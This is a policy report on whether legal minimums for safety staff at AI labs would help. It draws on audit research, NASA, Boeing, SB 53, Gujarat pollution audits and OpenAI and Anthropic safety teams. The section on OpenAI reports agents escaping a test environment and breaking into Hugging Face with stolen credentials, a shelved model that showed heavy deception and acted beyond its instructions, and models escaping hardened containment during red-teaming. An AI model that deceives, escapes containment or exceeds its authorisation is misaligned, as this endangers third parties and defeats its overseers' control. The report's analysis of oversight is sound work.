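Schuett notes that technical safety teams rarely see managing the company's risk as their job, and thinks labs should probably not assign them that job. A lab could therefore fill its quota with researchers who develop safer training methods and still have nobody whose job is to challenge a launch. Lawmakers could prevent this by setting separate minimums for risk staff and internal auditors.

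The model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those familiar with the model said their organization followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of units that auditors had examined reported a bigger fall in risk than managers of other units. But managers may feel safer after an audit even if nothing has changed.

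Critics say the model gives a false sense of security, because each group can assume that another will catch the problem. Risk staff can also be captured, and may not realize that they see only what the people running the work choose to show them. Internal auditors are supposed to notice such problems, but Schuett (2023) concedes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that senior management can capture them too.

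### Access to the board

A chief risk officer (CRO) who reports only to the chief executive depends on that person to pass bad news to the board. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) studied up to 372 American banks and found that those whose CRO reported directly to the board performed better in 2007 and 2008.

Aebi and colleagues judged a bank's performance by the return from holding its shares through the crisis and by its profit relative to its shareholders' investment. Both measure how well shareholders did, and a bank can do well for its shareholders by taking risks that would mostly hurt other people. That would be a bigger problem at an AI lab, where the worst accidents could harm millions of people who own no shares in it.

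The board's caution could also explain both the reporting line and the results, which is the same problem Ellul and Yerramilli faced. Their risk management index doesn't help here because it left out the reporting line.

The Dodd-Frank rules had chief risk officers (CROs) report directly to the board's risk committee, but researchers found no sign that the four banks that had to appoint one became safer. Wells Fargo's CRO also had access to the board, and the bank still kept its sales goals for years.

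### Data protection officers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, requires public bodies, and companies that handle personal data in certain risky ways, to appoint an independent data protection officer. Under Articles 37 to 39, the employer must give the officer enough resources and a direct line to top management. It may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalize them for doing it. The officer can have other duties as long as these don't create a conflict of interest. The officer advises and monitors but has no power to stop the employer from using the data.

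In 2023, regulators across Europe investigated whether data protection officers had the position and resources the law requires, according to DLA Piper's *EDPB coordinated enforcement action identifies areas of improvement* (2024). Most officers said they had the necessary skills and clear tasks and could act independently, according to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, published the results in *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The obstacles the report lists include too few resources and conflicts of interest.

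The data protection officers were describing their own independence, and an officer who feels independent may still have little effect on what the employer does. The obstacles are more informative because they show how an employer can weaken an officer it isn't allowed to punish. It can leave the officer without assistants, add so many other duties that little time remains for data protection, or appoint the head of IT, who then has to judge systems he or she chose.

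A staffing ratio would make it harder to leave a head of safety without assistants, but it would not stop a lab from giving the job to someone who also runs part of product development.

### NASA's safety office

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

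NASA's safety staff depended on funding from the programs they were supposed to check. Each program bought safety services from the safety office at one of NASA's centers, and its budget affected how much it could buy. The shuttle program could reduce scrutiny by buying less, and the safety experts knew that the program paid their wages.

After the Challenger accident in 1986, a presidential commission called for NASA to create a safety office with direct authority and independence from its programs. NASA created an office at its headquarters, but its head had no direct authority, and safety staff elsewhere still relied on the programs for funding. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that this arrangement left NASA without an independent and effective safety organization, but NASA still didn't centralize the funding.

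Some of the checks depended on one person. The head of shuttle safety at the Johnson Space Center had four roles, representing the center, the shuttle program and headquarters at different points. This person ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters while also advising the program on safety, and so had to independently assess their own work.

NASA told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. But a task force had reported in 2002 that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. During Columbia's flight, engineers wanted pictures of the damaged wing. Managers expected them to show that the pictures were mandatory, which the engineers couldn't do without knowing how bad the damage was. The engineers gave up, and the program's safety staff did not speak up for them.

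The burden of proof matters as much as the formal power to stop work. Suppose an AI lab's tests are inconclusive the day before a release. If safety staff must prove the model is dangerous before they can veto the release, the lab will release it. If the release needs their signature, and they sign only when the evidence shows the model is safe enough, the lab will have to wait.

The investigators found better arrangements than NASA's in the US Navy and at the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the Air Force. In the Navy's submarine safety program, managers can't relax a safety requirement without approval from a separate technical organization. NASA's shuttle had 4,222 components whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without review.

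The Navy had run nuclear reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation gives the Air Force a formal letter stating that it has independently verified that a rocket is ready for launch. The investigators reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches that Aerospace checked and 14.6% for commercial launches.

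These comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit of independence. The investigators chose organizations that had done well, and commercial companies may have used newer rockets or accepted more risk. The Aerospace Corporation also had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, so it could do its own analysis. NASA's safety teams were chronically understaffed and often had to argue in meetings against engineers who had far more information. Independence would have helped them less without more staff.

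The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to plan an independent safety program and an independent engineering authority before the shuttle flew again, and to report its progress to Congress every year.

### Boeing's certification staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees act on its behalf when it certifies aircraft. More than 1,000 people do this work, which includes approving designs, witnessing tests and inspecting parts. Boeing pays them, even though their decisions for the FAA can delay a Boeing aircraft.

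After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an outside review. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held more than 250 interviews. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, came out in February 2024.

By then Boeing had changed the reporting lines to protect these employees from pressure. The panel thought the new structure was better but still left room for retaliation, especially through salaries and the rankings used to decide furloughs. Some employees said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments they hadn't asked for. Others told the panel they had missed an expected raise, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*.

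Some of the change was not carried out in practice. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. A company supervisor with power over an engineer's pay could take part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA. The panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether its protections were working, and Boeing provided none.

The panel judged that Boeing had enough certification staff, although it worried that experienced people were leaving. Checking a staffing ratio would probably not have revealed any problem.

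Working for the regulator didn't always protect the staff's decisions either. FAA employees described cases in which FAA managers overruled both the certification staff and the FAA's own oversight team by making agreements with Boeing without consulting them. An AI regulator that gave a lab's safety staff similar duties would have to support them when the lab complained.

The panel gave Boeing six months to produce an action plan, but the head of the FAA cut this to 90 days, according to a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee. The FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) confirms that by September 2024 the agency had accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations and was tracking the work on each. It is easier to track whether a recommendation has been completed than whether employees still fear losing a raise.

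### Whistleblower protection for AI lab staff

Whistleblower laws cover both dismissal and lesser retaliation, such as the loss of a raise that Boeing's engineers could face. The main one for AI labs is California's SB 53. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model escaping the lab's control and injuring someone.

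A covered employee can report a danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Covered employees can also report a lab that breaks its own published safety framework.

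If an employee shows in court that a report probably contributed to a dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A judge can order temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider whether the lab's actions would discourage other employees from speaking up.

The largest labs must also have a channel for anonymous internal reports. They must send monthly updates to the employee who made a report, and share reports and their responses with officers and directors every quarter, excluding anyone the employee has accused. In effect, this gives a junior safety researcher access to the board that a lab might otherwise give only to its head of safety.

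The law has several gaps:

- It is unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that it could mean anyone who works on information security, or just a few members of the safety team. Other employees have protection under an older California law, but only when they report something illegal.
- Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection, though labs rely on both to test models. Early drafts covered contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. New York's general whistleblower law covers them, and it also protects reports of serious danger to a single person.
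- The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out some large dangers. An employee could report that a model might carry out a devastating cyberattack on its own, but not that it might do so on a criminal's instructions, unless the lab had also broken the law.
- The state can fine a lab only $10,000 for retaliating, though the employee can also sue for damages. Tech Policy Press' *California’s new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* adds that SB 53 sets no deadline of its own for bringing a case.
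- The attorney general has no clear duty to act on a danger that breaks no law, so a lab could leave the employee alone and release the model anyway.

The law protects people who make reports, but a lab can still close their whole safety team in a reorganization if it can show that it would have done so even if no one had made a report.

A staffing law could protect everyone the lab counts as safety staff, which would remove the uncertainty about who is covered. It would also discourage labs from relabeling other employees as safety staff, because a lab that added 330 product engineers to its count would give 330 more people the right to report it to the attorney general.

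### What independence costs

Independent staff can end up knowing less. At Boeing, some certification staff and other engineers hesitated to discuss whether a design met the rules, because a heated conversation could look like interference. Engineers with questions early in a design therefore had fewer experts to ask. Certification engineers outside Washington state, where Boeing has its main commercial plants, felt isolated and had little organized mentoring.

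Outside auditors are more independent than internal ones, but Schuett points out that they may lack context and that companies may not want to show them sensitive research. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats the choice between employees and outsiders as a trade-off between independence and information security. A lab can reduce the problem by giving independent staff a legal or contractual right to see models and test results, but they would still miss what engineers discuss informally. Huising's health physicists learned about such conversations by visiting the labs every two weeks.

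The power to stop work also slows it down. Suppose a lab makes 20 releases a year and its safety staff delay five of them by two weeks each. If only one of the five had a serious problem, the lab has lost eight weeks to false alarms. That may be justified if the problem could have killed people, but executives will see the eight weeks lost and may never know what the other two-week delay prevented. Safety staff will face pressure to stop fewer releases, which will be hard to resist if the same executives decide their pay.

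### The parts with the strongest support

The best evidence supports not letting people control the pay, assessments or budgets of the safety staff who check their work. Outside investigators found this kind of control at both NASA and Boeing, two very different organizations, and explained how it discouraged people from objecting. Neither case shows how many accidents removing it would prevent. But it can undermine every other part of independence, since someone who lost a raise after blocking one release will hesitate to block another.

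The examples of the Navy and the Aerospace Corporation provide reasonable support for required sign-off, but both organizations also had the expertise to judge what they were approving. If a lab gave a veto to three overworked researchers, they would probably either approve work without reviewing it properly or cause long delays.

The evidence for direct access to the board is weaker. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with it did better in a crisis, but the later experience of banks required to provide it is discouraging. Still, direct access costs little to provide, and without it a board may not hear warnings it needs to act on.

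There is less evidence that protection from dismissal changes decisions. Data protection officers have had it for years, and many still lack time and resources. It is still worth having, even if it achieves little alone, because staff without it would take a much bigger risk whenever they used their other powers.

A regulator could check who controls pay and budgets fairly easily, by asking who signed each safety employee's last review and who approved the department's spending. Boeing's experience suggests that the regulator should also ask the employees, without their managers present. The power to stop work is harder to check, because if a lab hasn't blocked a release in two years, it may have had no reason to, or its staff may have been afraid to try.

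## What safety teams inside AI labs have been able to change

At least one AI lab has blocked a release on safety grounds. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved a model that had shown too much deception in testing. That year, the company also put its safety teams under a research executive, lost its head of safety and dismissed three safety researchers. Most of the public evidence about safety teams comes from OpenAI because many of its disputes have reached the press.

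### Who decides on a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards for the company's most capable models. The group can recommend approving a release, or ask for more evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

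The policy does limit what leadership can approve. If a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous ability, OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also promises safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, adds that the company has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This helps safety staff, who, unlike NASA's engineers during Columbia's flight, don't have to prove the danger before anyone acts.

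OpenAI's executives still have a lot of discretion. The governance framework calls the decision about a threshold a holistic judgment, so two people can interpret the same test results differently. The rules can also change. Safety leaders may propose updates, but the legal department oversees the process and presents important changes to the board's safety committee.

Anthropic has come closer to giving a safety official a veto. Under the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided together whether safeguards were good enough. If they decided to go ahead, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors. But the officer, Jared Kaplan, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer, so he helped judge the safety of models he was in charge of building.

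Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed it to hold back a model if the required safeguards weren't ready, whatever its competitors did. The revision dropped that unilateral commitment and put more weight on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if a careful lab paused while others carried on. That may be true, but the change weakens the position of Anthropic's safety staff, who could once point to a written rule that required the company to stop. Now they may also have to persuade executives that stopping makes sense given what other labs are doing, and hiring more safety staff wouldn't restore the rule.

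The other labs' published policies also leave the decision to management. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a corporate governance body to approve the safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release of a model that has reached a dangerous threshold. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. In its framework from the same year, xAI planned to make someone responsible for each major risk, but that responsibility would not necessarily include the power to stop a release.

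Safety staff at OpenAI have more power over work in progress. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that monitors the company's models during training and testing. If the software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, without first having to persuade an executive.

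A rule like this needs enough people to answer the alarms. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five people working 40 hours each. xAI's reported two or three safety staff could provide constant cover only by being on call while they slept. A staffing minimum would therefore help most at the labs with the smallest teams.

### When safety findings changed a plan

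OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how a written threshold can lead a company to act on a test result. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that its evaluations could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, which was still in development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would expand testing, slow development and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

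By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if it had the right tools and access. OpenAI released Astra in early September with stronger safeguards.

This counts as real safety work, because the company probably would not have slowed development or added those safeguards without the evaluations. But the staff's influence was limited. The company released the model about a month after the first warning, even though further testing had confirmed the danger.

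An accident in July had made executives more willing to listen. A swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI said Astra was not involved.

OpenAI responded by pausing many experiments in which its most advanced models could run code or reach the internet. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and earning rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI acknowledged that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources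 toward safety.

More staff might have helped before the July break-in. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Extra engineers could have expanded the monitoring sooner, but they would also have needed computing power. OpenAI estimates that the expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. TD Bank had a similar gap in its transaction monitoring, and its compliance employees couldn't get approval to close it.

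By October OpenAI was resuming its frontier training. Before resuming, it used its strongest models to attack its new containment. They found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A count of safety staff would largely leave out this useful work, because AI agents did much of the searching.

### The model OpenAI shelved

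The clearest case of a safety finding overriding a commercial plan is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. On September 28 the company confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

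OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had expected the model to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). Deception and unauthorized actions could also do the most harm in those tasks.

Three things may have made the decision easier. OpenAI had already launched GPT-6 Astra that month, followed by two other GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, so it had other new models to sell. After the break-in at Hugging Face, another incident would have been much more embarrassing. Customers also don't want an agent that lies to them or uses their apps without permission, so the product team had its own reasons to object. A model that worked perfectly for customers but helped a few of them build weapons would be a harder test of the safety team's influence.

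More safety staff probably wouldn't have changed the outcome, because the existing staff found the problem and executives acted on it. A larger team might have found it earlier in training, when it could have been easier to fix. Jain's seniority and her access to the finished model before launch matter more than the size of her team.

There are fewer documented examples at other labs. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models had, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards included filters to block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model. As with Astra, the staff didn't have to prove the danger, and the company added protections instead of canceling the model. Safety staff probably affect releases most often through such compromises.

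Safety staff can do much less once a launch date is fixed. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its testing of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a planned launch, and had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests were finished. The company said the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it had not cut corners. More testers could have run more tests that week, but they would still have had little time to investigate a strange result, and managers would still have had a reason to keep to the launch date.

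### Safety teams that OpenAI broke up

Reorganizations have repeatedly disrupted OpenAI's safety work. The best-known case is the Superalignment team, which OpenAI disbanded after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities (Fortune, 2024). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied publicly that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024).

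OpenAI's Superalignment team never got the computing power the company had promised. This was its main problem, and hiring more researchers would not have solved it. Doubling the team from 25 people to 50 without adding chips would have improved OpenAI's safety staffing ratio but halved the computing power available to each researcher.

Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by August 2024, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague, said the resignations had decimated the group working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people at most tasks.

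That autumn OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which had studied how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, left because he thought he could be more effective outside the company. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with him, later resigned, citing his departure and the end of the team as reasons, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*.

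In 2025 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had run the Preparedness team responsible for catastrophic risks, stepped down and announced that he was now an intern at the company. The news site Obsolete pointed out that he had left the role weeks before it became public.

A legal minimum for safety staff could have forced OpenAI to replace the people who left. But a new researcher wouldn't know which product managers to trust or why an old test had failed, and might need years to gain the standing that Leike or Schulman had. OpenAI could restore its ratio of safety staff within months and still have lost much of its ability to challenge a launch.

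### Safety under a research executive

In July 2026 OpenAI went further and put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, left the company, and Jain became interim head. Stan noted that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead.

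The argument for this arrangement is that safety work is more effective when it is part of research. A separate team may see a model only when it is nearly finished, and can then do little more than test it and raise objections. Researchers who work on training can change how the model learns. For example, if a training method rewards a model for hiding its mistakes, they can fix the reward instead of adding a filter months later. After the July break-in, OpenAI planned to apply its alignment techniques at more stages of training, which depended on this kind of work.

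Huising's study of health physicists partly supports this argument, since the physicists gained authority by working closely with the labs they inspected. But the scientists in those labs didn't control the physicists' jobs, whereas OpenAI has put the safety staff and the research they check under one executive. When a training run is late and the safety team wants another two weeks, that executive has to choose between her responsibilities for safety and for research.

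OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than three months after the merger, so safety staff could evidently still stop a release in the new structure. One decision isn't enough to show whether that structure is better, especially so soon after a serious incident. It would be more useful to compare how often OpenAI delayed or changed releases of similarly risky models in the year before the merger and the year after, but the company has not published such a record.

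A staffing ratio couldn't detect a change like this, because the number of safety staff could stay the same.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The next reorganization is harder to judge because the company and the press describe it differently. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says that separate senior employees took over its work on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

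OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had strong leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw its story. Both sides seem to agree that specialists now run the separate subjects, but to disagree about whether they still form a team.

The disagreement matters because some dangers span more than one specialty. Suppose a model can break into a laboratory's computers and also knows how to alter a virus. The cybersecurity specialist might rate its hacking as manageable, and the biology specialist might assume it couldn't reach any equipment. Someone has to combine the two findings. Jain could do that, but she also runs the rest of the company's safety systems.

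Splitting up the work might also have improved it, because biology experts who sit with the people training the model may catch problems that a central team would miss. Either way, hiring ten more specialists in each subject wouldn't ensure that anyone looked at the subjects in combination.

### Three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. A week later the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter to the company's safety committees and Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that the company's statements about them had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

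OpenAI called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan noted that the company gave no more specific reason.

Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable, so that people could monitor it. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

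Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A lab has good reason to restrict what employees share, since a carelessly shared document could help someone steal or misuse a model. But "sensitive information" is a broad category, and a safety researcher working with an outside evaluator has to share some of it. If it's unclear what employees are allowed to share, careful ones may share nothing.

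More staff would have made no difference here. If OpenAI had roughly 200 safety staff, as Mentat reported, losing three would have cut the total by only 1.5%, but it could have a much larger effect on how the remaining staff work. A researcher who has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs may wait for a lawyer's approval before answering an evaluator's question, and the evaluator may finish the report without the answer.

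It is also unclear whether whistleblower law would have helped them, because California's law protects reports to public authorities and to colleagues with the power to act, and METR is neither.

In their letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company. OpenAI began doing so in November with four organizations, including METR, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company may have been planning this already, so crediting the letter would be too generous.

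### People who resigned

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI the week news of the dismissals broke, though press reports did not link the two events. In three and a half years there, he had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued in an essay for The Atlantic that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and should be as rigorous as nuclear plants. He wrote that the rush from one launch to the next left OpenAI too little time for care.

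Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's practice of releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were getting bigger as the models became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it continued to improve its safety measures.

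The company could defend its practice by arguing that some problems appear only when millions of people use a model. That argument is strongest when the first failure is small enough to learn from, and much weaker for a model that can break into well-protected systems.

Robinson seems to have lacked time most of all. Twelve reports in 42 months averages one every three and a half months, but OpenAI launched three GPT-6 models in September 2026 alone. More writers and testers would have helped somewhat, because they could have handled several launches at once, but they would have helped less if the company had used the added capacity to launch models even faster.

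OpenAI has accepted part of the case for greater rigor. On September 28, a few days before the essay appeared, it argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal the company is working toward. If OpenAI follows through, people like Robinson would write documents that training depends on, instead of reports that accompany a launch.

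Anthropic has lost safety staff too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He didn't describe a particular decision that went against his team, so we can't tell much from his letter about whether more staff would have helped.

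In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, left Anthropic over similar concerns. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he thought the two companies were too focused on beating each other. A larger safety team at either lab wouldn't remove the pressure to compete, though a rule that applied to both might ease it.

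Resignation counts are a poor measure of a lab's safety. Tech Brew (2026) reported that at least four prominent people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February, but one of them, Zoë Hitzig, left OpenAI over its advertising plans. Others may have had better offers elsewhere.

Safety researchers can sometimes bring about changes by resigning that they couldn't while employed. In September 2026 Altman told employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) linked this more cautious approach to employee resignations, warnings from former researchers, and the security incidents. The effects of these three factors cannot be separated. A safety researcher can also resign only once, and the lab then has one fewer person who might object to the next release.

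### Who gets heard

These cases are a biased sample of what safety teams do, just as court cases are a biased sample of what bank compliance departments do. A researcher who persuades a colleague to fix a training problem has no reason to publicize it. People who lose an argument and resign are much more likely to explain themselves in public.

The public record can also overstate safety teams' influence, because labs can publicize releases they delayed and keep quiet about warnings they ignored. Employees who know about those warnings may be unable to talk. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, criticized OpenAI exit agreements that put former employees at risk of losing stock worth millions of dollars if they explained why they resigned. OpenAI said later the same month that it would not enforce those terms, but some people had already left without explaining why.

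Interviews with people who still do the work can correct some of this bias. The best-known studies cover ethics staff at technology companies, whose jobs resemble those of safety staff. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd interviewed people responsible for ethics at Silicon Valley firms. They found that three attitudes common in the industry shaped what these employees could do. Engineers assumed that talented people could work out ethical problems for themselves, engineers preferred problems with a technical solution, and everyone took for granted that a company could be only as ethical as the market allowed.

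An ethics employee could therefore more easily get a better tool for detecting bias than persuade the company not to sell a profitable product. The same beliefs could affect a safety team. Engineers would probably welcome a classifier that blocks dangerous questions, but might resist a proposal to delay the model until someone understood why it gave deceptive answers. If the lab hired more people who share those beliefs, they would build more classifiers.

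Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people who worked on AI ethics for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They found the kind of decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, with companies' stated principles only loosely connected to what product teams did. Three obstacles came up repeatedly:

- Product launches took priority, so ethics staff struggled to get time for anything that might delay one.
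- Companies rewarded progress on numerical goals, and ethical improvements were hard to count.
- Frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on for information and cooperation.

Employees who raised ethical problems also took personal risks, and the risks were greater for people from marginalized groups. Companies had announced principles for everyone to follow, but left a few individuals to take the risk of insisting on them.

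Both studies relied on small groups of people who agreed to talk, so neither can show how often ethics staff succeeded. Most of these people worked on harms such as unfair treatment, which are easier to observe than catastrophic risks. But the obstacles they described closely match what happened at OpenAI, where Robinson complained about the pace of launches and the company repeatedly reorganized its safety teams.

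Extra staff could ease the first obstacle by finishing tests sooner, but they would do little about the second. They could make the third worse, because a lab that had to hire several hundred safety staff quickly would probably reorganize them several times while it worked out where to put them.

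## Audits and penalties that check whether the staff do real work

A lab can reorganize its safety staff several times a year and still truthfully report that it employs enough of them. If a law is meant to ensure more than a headcount, someone needs to check what the staff do and have a reason to report the truth. The best evidence on how to arrange this comes from factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

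Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution three times a year. Each factory originally chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors typically charged about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The state regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

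Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants around the state's two largest cities. About half of the plants, chosen at random, came under a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
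- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system, but the researchers rechecked some of them near the end without telling the auditors in advance. For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit. The rechecks found that 59% were. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%.

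About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, a drop of 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% when it was above ten times the limit. Honest audits changed behavior mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty.

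The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Weaker evidence suggests that accuracy pay mattered, since reported pollution under the new system had been falling but jumped when the bonuses began, while reports from the other plants stayed level. Rechecks may also have helped on their own, since auditors became more accurate at old-system plants soon after their work there was rechecked. Better auditors can't fully explain the results, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one.

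The changes also depend on each other. If a plant can still choose its auditor, it can pick a lenient one even when the fee is flat. If nobody rechecks the readings, an auditor can take a bribe on top of the higher fee.

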